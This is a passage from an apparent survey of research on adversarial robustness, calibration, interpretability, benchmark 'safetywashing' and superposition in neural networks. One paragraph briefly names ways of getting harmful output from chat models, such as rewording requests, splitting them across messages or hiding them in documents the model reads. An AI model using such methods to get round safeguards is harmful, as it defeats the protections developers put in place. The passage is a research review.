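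Adversarial training improved the synthetic images substantially. Participants using these images did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other model except GoogLeNet, the oldest in the comparison. This measurement of human performance supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues. But natural photographs were far more helpful for every model, including the robust one. Participants using photographs scored around 80% whatever the model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant.

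So adversarial training seems to have improved a tool for examining units more than the units themselves. If the robust network's units had been much easier to understand, people should also have done clearly better with natural examples. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests a possible reason why synthetic images are weak. It found that one well-known classifier processes visualizations of last-layer units very differently from natural photographs through most of the network, so a synthetic image can activate a unit for different reasons than a photograph does.

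Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs they chose between were extreme cases. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs for two models, neither adversarially trained. Scores dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones.

A follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a program that compares images for similarity. Its scores closely matched the human ones, which made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. This complicates any comparison of robust and ordinary networks, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. If a robust network's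 units were easier to name, that might be because the network had learned simpler and less useful features, so a fair test would compare networks of equal accuracy.

### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

Elimadi made such a comparison in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, holding performance on one task almost constant. Starting from the same trained weights, Elimadi trained one copy normally and several others adversarially, on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. The adversarial training perturbed the token embeddings. In the most robust copy, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.36 instead of 1.64.

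The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears once. All copies completed more than 99% of these sentences correctly, so differences in their internal workings can't simply reflect a loss of skill.

Elimadi then trained matching sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies. The robust copy had 1,196 active features at the relevant positions, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy, and its autoencoder reconstructed the activations with 2.65% less error. By these measures, which relate to superposition, the robust copy has a simpler internal code, but nobody tested whether people find its features easier to name.

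A simpler code needn't mean a simpler computation, so Elimadi also searched for circuits. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. The network in this study has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, or *edges*. An automatic method ranks the edges by their estimated importance to the task, and the circuit keeps the top $k$.

*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour survives. The researcher runs the network on a sentence, but replaces the signal along every edge outside the circuit with the signal from a corrupted sentence, in which the two names have changed places. If $Y$ is the lead of the right name over the wrong one in the network's scores, faithfulness is

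$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{full network})-Y(\text{corrupted})}.$$

Suppose the lead is 4 in the full network, −4 on the corrupted sentence and 2.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 6.8/8, or 85%. At 0% the circuit restores none of the behaviour, and at 100% it restores all of it. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit.

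| Edges kept (Elimadi) | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, faithfulness | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust model, faithfulness | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Both models first reach 85% at 1,000 edges. The robust model also reaches 90% at 1,000 edges, while the other needs 4,000. For 95%, the robust model needs 2,000 edges and the other needs 16,000. The other robust copies that passed Elimadi's checks also needed only 2,000 edges for 95%. In a repeat with text from another source, the robust model needed 2,000 edges for 95% and the other model needed 8,000.

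The eightfold difference at 95% depends partly on how circuit size is counted. The robust model's faithfulness falls back to 92% at 4,000 edges, where the models are only two points apart, and passes 95% again only at 8,000. If the count is the size from which faithfulness stays above 95% at every size tested, the difference is twofold, 8,000 edges against 16,000. The robust circuit does seem to be smaller when the researcher wants nearly all of the behaviour, but how much smaller is uncertain. Even a circuit of 1,000 edges among 156 components is far too complex for a person to take in.

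Adversarial training also made the model worse at a second task, in which it is given the year an event began and has to predict a later year for the event's end. The score, which is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to other years, fell from 0.671 to 0.442. The robust model used fewer features on this task too, 360 instead of 563, but that may only reflect its worse performance. The firmest evidence about circuits therefore comes from one task in one small model, and larger language models may behave differently.

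### How robust current models are

Adversarial training was originally meant to make models resist attacks, and on images it partly does, which makes any benefit for interpretability more useful. Swin-L, the strongest of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used in 2026, gets 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. It gets 62.3% right after AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, has changed each pixel value by up to four steps out of 255. The weakest, a much smaller ResNet-101, gets 71.0% and 42.2%. An ordinary network usually gets almost nothing right under such attacks.

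This resistance covers much larger changes than the Lipschitz certificates do. Changing every pixel value of a standard ImageNet picture by four steps is a change of length 6, while the ImageNet certificates in the previous section covered changes only up to length 1. But the 62.3% is a test result, which a better attack could lower. For the ResNet-101, replacing a simpler attack with AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2%. A network trained against small changes to each pixel may also still fail if someone rotates the picture or distorts it smoothly.

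Even Swin-L still loses more than a fifth of its correct answers when images are changed in ways people barely notice, and on ordinary pictures it makes about twice as many mistakes as the best unconstrained classifiers. Adversarial training has made small perturbations harder to exploit but has not solved the problem, even in the setting where researchers have worked on it longest.

Language models are harder to protect because nobody has a good definition of the changes they should ignore. Elimadi's training protects against small changes to the embeddings, but someone seeking dangerous instructions from a chat model can rewrite the whole request, spread it over several messages or hide it in a document the model will read. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters that screen questions and answers, so attacks take more work but are still possible. Benchmark scores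 are also hard to compare, because a low attack success rate may only mean that the attackers gave up too early.

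## Training methods said to improve several safety measures at once, 2019 to 2026

Researchers designed adversarial training to resist attacks and were surprised that it also affected interpretability. From 2019, other groups set out to gain several benefits at once by changing how image classifiers are trained. They tested whether the classifiers became more robust, better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

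### A classifier that also models its inputs

An ordinary classifier learns which label fits a picture, but not how probable the picture is. An estimate of that probability could plausibly help with all three problems, because strange inputs and many adversarial examples are improbable. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that a classifier's logits can already represent this probability.

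Write $f_y(x)$ for the logit of label $y$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training makes no use of the logits' overall level. The *joint energy-based model* (JEM) uses that level to represent the probability of the picture:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}, \qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)} .$$

$E(x)$ is the picture's *energy*, and a lower energy means a more probable picture. $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Suppose a network with three labels gives one picture the logits 5, 1 and 1 and another the logits 1, −3 and −3. It assigns the first label a probability of 96.5% for both pictures, but their energies are about −5 and −1, so it assigns the first picture about 55 times the probability of the second.

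Training maximizes $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed. To increase the second, training lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures the model generates. To generate one, the algorithm starts from noise or an earlier generated picture and changes the pixels in 20 small, slightly random steps that lower the energy. These steps resemble the inner loop of adversarial training.

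On CIFAR-100, Grathwohl and colleagues found an ordinary network badly overconfident and JEM almost perfectly calibrated, though JEM was less accurate (72.2% versus 74.2%). JEM also resisted attacks better than the ordinary network, but at many attack sizes it did worse than adversarially trained networks. Running a few sampling steps before classification, which move an input toward more probable pictures, made JEM more resistant. The team followed good practice by letting the attacker use gradients through those steps and by also trying attacks that need no gradients, but the tests took so much computing that they covered only 300 pictures.

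The results for unfamiliar pictures were much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The table gives scores, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. SADA-JEM is a later version, described below.

| Network and score used | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
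| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SADA-JEM with 20 sampling steps, energy | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

JEM's energy easily beat the probabilities from earlier generative models, some of which rated house numbers as more probable than the training pictures. But it did worse than the energy of an ordinary classifier that had never learned to model pictures, so the benefit here came from the energy formula rather than JEM's joint training.

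### Unstable training and later versions

Nobody can compute $Z$, so training depends on the generated pictures being a fair sample from the model's probability distribution. Training stays stable only while real and generated pictures have similar energies. Occasionally a stored picture had a far higher energy than the rest, which produced a gradient orders of magnitude too large and ruined the run. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) suggests that classification alone doesn't fail this way because label probabilities, unlike energies, must stay between 0 and 1.

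Grathwohl and colleagues restarted failed runs from saved copies, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of sampling steps. They claimed "little overhead" in their abstract, but each update needs 20 sampling steps, and each of those takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

*JEM++* (2021) changed JEM to improve accuracy, stability and speed, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 94.1%. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, then added sharpness-aware minimization and stopped using cropped and padded pictures to train the energy. Their version, SADA-JEM, was stable with as few as five sampling steps. With ten, it reached 96.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for JEM and 5.5 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 96.2%, or 97.2%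 with sharpness-aware minimization, so joint training still lowered accuracy by about a point. On CIFAR-100, the best version was four points less accurate than an ordinary classifier trained without sharpness-aware minimization.

In the same experiments, improving one safety measure made others worse. Raising the number of sampling steps from five to 20 improved the detection of celebrity faces from 0.82 to 0.95, but it made the network much less robust and slightly worse calibrated. This is probably because longer sampling generates pictures closer to real ones, so training raises the energy steeply near the real data, which an attacker can exploit. Users of SADA-JEM therefore have to decide which safety measure matters most.

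Yang and colleagues thought their method required too much computation for ImageNet. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) extends joint energy-based models to adversarial examples, treating them as high-energy inputs. But *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still used CIFAR-10, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested these models almost only on images.

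### PixMix

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) takes much less compute and changes only the training pictures. It uses a collection of 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations. The program starts with a training photograph, sometimes after an ordinary alteration such as a rotation. In each of up to four rounds, it adds or multiplies in either a picture from the collection or an altered copy of the same photograph. The label stays the same. The idea is that fractals contain organized structure that random noise lacks, so a network has to learn to classify the photograph despite that structure.

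According to the subtitle, such pictures "Comprehensively Improve Safety Measures". The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 as percentages, and lower is better except in the last row. The third column comes from a control experiment that used the mixing program without fractals or feature visualizations.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixing without the special pictures | PixMix | Best other method |
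|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted pictures | 50.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 (AugMix) |
| Changed answers during gradual alterations | 10.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 (AugMix) |
| Error under attack | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 (AugMix) |
| Calibration error on corrupted pictures | 31.2 | 15.5 | 8.1 | 13.0 (Mixup) |
| Detection of unfamiliar pictures | 77.7 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 90.3 (Outlier Exposure) |

PixMix improved all five measures. AugMix also improved all five on CIFAR-100, but by less, and on CIFAR-10 it made models worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. The other five methods each made at least one measure worse on CIFAR-100. Mixing a photograph with altered copies of itself alone gave between 68% and 86% of PixMix's improvement on every measure except resistance to adversarial attacks. The fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix also mixes in helped most with calibration, and they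 account for nearly all of the small gain under attack.

That gain is too small to count as a defence. The attack could change each pixel value by at most two steps out of 255, and the PixMix classifier still misclassified 93% of the pictures. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every method in the main comparison to zero. The adversarially trained classifiers discussed earlier keep 42% to 62% accuracy on ImageNet against changes up to twice as large.

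PixMix's other benefits carried over to ImageNet. Error on ordinary pictures fell from 23.9% to 22.6%, and calibration error on corrupted pictures fell from 12.0% to 6.3%. Specialist methods did better in a few places:

- **Paintings, cartoons and other renditions.** PixMix had an error of 60.1%. SIN, which trains on photographs restyled to look like artworks, had 58.5%, though it lost accuracy on ordinary pictures.
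- **Stable predictions.** ANT, which trains on deliberately difficult noise, scored 48.0 against 51.1 for PixMix (lower is better). Most of that advantage came from test pictures that were themselves noisy. An adversarially trained network scored 29.2.
- **Realistic unfamiliar pictures.** Outlier Exposure trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of pictures from outside its classes. In a test with networks trained to recognize places, its detection score for ImageNet photographs was 86.5%, compared with 71.5% for PixMix. PixMix did better on artificial noise, which it detected perfectly.

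The narrow version of the claim holds up well for image classifiers, where one change that required little compute improved several safety measures at once without reducing accuracy. The broad version fails on adversarial examples, and no part of the method obviously applies to text.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training, by contrast, greatly improves one measure but worsens others. In the ImageNet experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, training against pixel-value changes of eight steps out of 255 raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 23.9% to 45.5%. The network also did worse on corrupted pictures, and its score for detecting unfamiliar ones fell from 79.7% to 69.8%.

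Defences against adversarial examples can also weaken privacy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular example had been in the training set, which would be a serious leak if the examples were medical records. With some defences, the outsider's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as with an ordinary network. A plausible reason is that adversarial training fits the whole neighbourhood of each training example, so those examples stand out more from new ones.

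The benefits can also be very unequal. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of ordinary car pictures and 67% of those under attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures of each class, so a shortage of cat pictures can't be the reason. An average robustness score would hide this difference, which could matter a great deal if the classes were groups of people or types of road user.

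### Does robustness bring calibration?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a direct link between calibration and robustness to attack. They found the smallest change to each test picture that altered an ordinary network's answer, then sorted the pictures into ten equal groups by the size of that change. Calibration error tended to be worst for pictures that were easy to attack and was close to zero for the hardest to attack. The pattern was clear on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ImageNet showed the same general trend, except that the most easily attacked pictures were relatively well calibrated.

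This compares pictures within one network, so it doesn't show that a more robust network would be better calibrated. Difficulty could explain both problems, since an ambiguous picture is likely to lie near the boundary between two answers and to be misclassified with too much confidence. The remedy Qin and colleagues built on the finding doesn't depend on the cause. It uses *label smoothing*, which trains a network toward, say, 91% for the right answer and 1% for each of nine others instead of 100% and zero. Their version smooths more for training pictures that are easy to attack, and adjusts the amount using held-out data. It improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing did, especially on shifted data.

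*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 robust image classifiers with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The robust classifiers were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, but they were not always better calibrated, particularly on unaltered images.

Those two findings are compatible because the study defines overconfidence as average confidence in wrong answers. A network that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is also 90% confident in its wrong answers. The reported calibration errors are harder to interpret. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, they average 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. By the usual definition, a highly confident network that gets 95% of the pictures right should have an error of about 0.05. Some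 robust networks had also used additional data that their ordinary counterparts had not, so adversarial training was not the only difference within those pairs.

Adversarial training probably lowers confidence because the network often misclassifies the attacked pictures it trains on, and the loss penalizes confident errors. As with Bayesian averaging, lower confidence improves calibration only where the network was overconfident. The ImageNet results from Hendrycks and colleagues fit this explanation. Adversarial training cut the calibration error on renditions from 19.7% to 10.2% but raised it on ordinary pictures from 5.6% to 15.5%.

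Poor calibration can also make a model look more robust than it is. Automatic attacks on text classifiers typically look for edits that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. If that confidence hardly varies, because it is always near 100% or always near guessing, the attack gets little information about which edits matter and misses weaknesses. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found models that looked up to three times as robust as the baseline for this reason. Some had become extremely overconfident as a side effect of their training.

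Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the researchers corrected the model's confidence with temperature scaling before the attack. Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's decisions, so it can't have created the weaknesses the attack then exposed. Raina and colleagues recommend this correction in every robustness test. Without it, a training method that changes both a model's confidence and its measured robustness may not have improved either one.

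### Safety scores that rise with capability

Several safety scores can also improve together because the model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. As a measure of each model's capability, they used the first *principal component*, which is the weighted sum of test scores that varied most across the models. It captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, with all benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer.

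| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
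| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. On the rest, more capable models were either barely safer or less safe.

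Even for a single property, the result can depend on the choice of measure. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score but only 20.1% with a measure of calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as answers become more accurate. For the model described earlier that is right 70% of the time at 90% confidence, these terms are $0.2^2=0.04$ and $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so most of its score reflects accuracy rather than calibration.

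JEM and PixMix partly pass this test. JEM improved calibration and robustness but lost accuracy, so a general gain in capability can't explain those improvements. PixMix halved the calibration error on corrupted images while raising ImageNet accuracy by only 1.3 points.

A safety benefit can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off, and Ren and colleagues accept that such a property may improve with scale. They object to presenting that improvement as the result of safety research, and they think researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. Another objection to their argument is that a fair experiment compares two training methods on the same model, which largely controls for capability. They answer that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on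 corrupted images, early papers used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later papers drifted away from them.

More recent studies confirm that the relationship between safety and general capability varies, and one shows that a small sample can mislead. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models choose to use dangerous tools and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a recorded agent session was unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe sessions had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe sessions that a model recognized as safe had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models,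 but 0.16 across 20.

Another flaw in R-Judge's main score is that a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored got less than that, even though those five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent.

The benchmarks also ranked the models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models in the comparison, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognizing safe sessions, correctly identifying only 4% of them. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe because it fails at the tasks it attempts.

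## Superposition as a common cause of opacity and fragility, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, *superposition* became a popular candidate for a common cause of neural networks being hard to interpret and easy to fool. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share dimensions and interfere with one another.

In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this happens because a network has more features to record than neurons to record them in, so the features have to share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that superposition makes adversarial examples possible. If both ideas are right,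 removing superposition would make a network both readable and robust. This broad claim goes further than the paper's measurements, which showed that very small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features.

### How features share dimensions

The toy model squeezes a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b).$$

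Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 and is often exactly zero. The matrix $W$ gives every feature a direction in the narrow layer, and its transpose reads the features back out. Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to make $x'$ close to $x$. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ are the overlaps between directions. An overlap of 0.1 means that one feature adds a tenth of its value to another's readout.

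Features can share a dimension with few errors because most features are absent most of the time. For example, a layer with two features, one dimension, $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias stores $x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the readouts are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, the layer stores 0.3 and both readouts are wrong. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this layer makes a mistake only when both are active, which is 0.25% of the time. A layer that represents only the first feature misses the second 5% of the time.

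Researchers call this arrangement of opposite directions *antipodal*. It stops working if the features are always active, because every input then causes a collision. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were dense, a model with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. As the features became sparser, the model began to represent more of them.

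Small positive overlaps are also tolerable. If an active feature with value 0.8 overlaps an absent one by 0.1, it adds 0.08 to the absent feature's readout. A bias of −0.1 lowers this to −0.02, which the ReLU sets to zero.

### How interference could help an attacker

The bias only works while the leaks stay small, and an attacker can make many of them add up. Leave out the ReLU and the bias, and suppose that $k$ other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. The target's readout is then

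$$r = x_t + 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k).$$

Without the overlaps, a change of length $\varepsilon$ to the input can move the readout by at most $\varepsilon$. With them, the best attack changes every input in proportion to its coefficient and moves the readout by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 0.01k}.$$

At $k = 400$ the square root is 2.2. An attack of length 0.1 raises the readout by 0.22, even though it raises the target's own input by only 0.045 and each of the others by 0.0045. A random change of the same length typically moves the readout by about 0.01. Interference that is harmless on average can therefore make the readout vulnerable to attack.

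No arrangement of directions avoids this. If $n$ features with directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the average squared sensitivity of their readouts is at least $n/m$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions that is 5, the square root of which again gives a sensitivity of about 2.2. The effect is modest for a single layer. Ten such layers could in principle raise the sensitivity to about 3,000, but the work on Lipschitz bounds showed that multiplying layer sensitivities can greatly exaggerate a network's true sensitivity.

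### Early objections

Elhage and colleagues measured superposition in *features per dimension*, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. Each learned feature's weight vector has a length of about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of learned features. Toy models with more features per dimension were easier to attack.

Critics replied in 2023 that this was only a correlation. They argued that a network that has learned more features gives an attacker more to exploit, whether or not the features interfere. They also objected to the measure because, in an ordinary ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples its measured features per dimension but leaves every decision the same. Measures of flatness had already faced the same rescaling problem.

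The second objection has a good answer for the toy model. That model uses one matrix both to compress and to rebuild its input, so rescaling the matrix changes the loss. Elhage and colleagues also had a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly agreed with the cruder measure, features per dimension. But the objection does rule out applying features per dimension to other networks.

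The critics relied most on evidence from real networks. If narrow layers force features to share neurons, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones of similar size and accuracy, but a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues had found the opposite. Defenders of the hypothesis replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The critics answered that a thin layer carrying the same information about a picture must hold more of it in each neuron. The exchange could not settle much because neither side had a way to measure superposition in the networks they were arguing about.

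### Interventions in both directions

An experiment that changes superposition is better evidence than a correlation, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) ran several in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active from all of the inputs to a tenth of them. They then attacked each model with changes a tenth as long as a typical input. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. The one clear exception was a dip where the models had arranged their features in antipodal pairs.

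They then reversed the experiment by training models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training made the models more robust and reduced their features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

These results are much stronger evidence than the original correlation, but they don't fully answer the critics. Gorton and Lewis changed superposition by changing the data and kept the number of dimensions at 20, so models with more features per dimension always had more features in total. Varying the number of dimensions as well as the number of features would separate the two explanations. The robust models were also often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the total amount of superposition can't fully explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis conjecture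 that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody knows how to turn superposition up or down in a trained image classifier. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust training makes activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

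In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 autoencoder features on average, compared with 128 for pictures altered by a one-step attack and 351 for pictures altered by a multi-step attack. The increase under the multi-step attack is consistent with attackers exploiting interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may also need more features to describe any unusual activation.

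Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples, partly because it could explain many other findings. Perturbations would look like noise because they work through many features unrelated to the target. Making a network more robust would reduce its accuracy because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that networks can learn from pictures whose labels look wrong, which Gorton and Lewis explain by saying that the perturbations contain traces of useful features. Fitting so many facts makes the explanation attractive, but most of them were known before anyone proposed it, so they are a weaker test than a new prediction would be.

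### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did make new predictions. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Write $w_j$ for the direction of class $j$. The change that most helps class $k$ overtake class $j$ alters the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

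$$w_i^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Suppose the directions for five classes are spread evenly around a circle, numbered in order, and the attacker wants class 2 to overtake class 1. By the formula, the best attack changes the evidence for class 1 by −0.69 and for class 2 by +0.69, but it changes the evidence for class 3 by +1.12 and for class 5 by −1.12. Most of the change is therefore to classes the attacker isn't targeting. If the directions were all at right angles, the attack would not change the evidence for those classes.

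A standard attack algorithm found nearly the same changes without being given the formula. The cosine similarity between its attacks and the predicted ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero, but they are a weak baseline because any successful attack has to cross the same boundary. A replication found the same match and added a harder comparison, using only random directions that happened to fool the network. These scored 0.64 in the smallest setting and 0.21 in the largest, still well below the algorithm's attacks.

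The theory would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues made toy models arrange their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer before the output also had the structure the theory predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, so a network with no superposition could still be easy to fool. This claim is more cautious than the one Gorton and Lewis consider, and the evidence supports it better.

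### When adversarial training adds features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested many small image classifiers and found that making a network robust often did not reduce its superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, it should have fallen consistently.

They needed a measure that works without knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

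$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as only 1.2. On toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true level of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. With two classes, it raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Networks lost more features or gained fewer on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that is harder to classify than MNIST's digits.

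Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds defensive features if it has spare capacity and has to drop features if it doesn't. This could also explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet18 trained on it may well have little spare capacity. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, lost features in its early layers and gained many in its later ones.

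The absolute counts depend on the settings of the autoencoder, so only comparisons between similarly measured networks are very informative. The experiments show that a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, as wide networks did under adversarial training. Removing superposition is therefore not the only way to make a network robust. But the experiments changed robustness and measured superposition, so they don't show that extra superposition is harmless.

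### Dropping the fragile features

Adversarial training sometimes reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposes that it does so by making a network abandon non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had described. The network then has fewer features to represent, and so less superposition.

Elimadi used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis but chose in advance which features would be fragile. Of the 100 features, 70 were fragile, with values up to 0.2, and the other 30 had values up to 6. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

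The set-up made this perfect match likely. The attack was a tenth as long as a typical input, or about 1 with these values, which is several times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker could overwrite any weak feature, so keeping those features would have helped the model little. Elimadi also chose the four levels from a range where robust and ordinary models differ. When features are active 2% of the time or less, both kinds of model keep all of them. Elimadi acknowledges that the explanation still needs testing in real networks. The earlier GPT-2 experiment, in which a robust copy used fewer features, is consistent with it but doesn't show which features the model dropped.

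If the explanation is right, it weakens the case that superposition is the root cause of fragility. Dropping fragile features would by itself make a network more robust, and the lower superposition could be partly a by-product of dropping them.

### Sparse autoencoders in safety work

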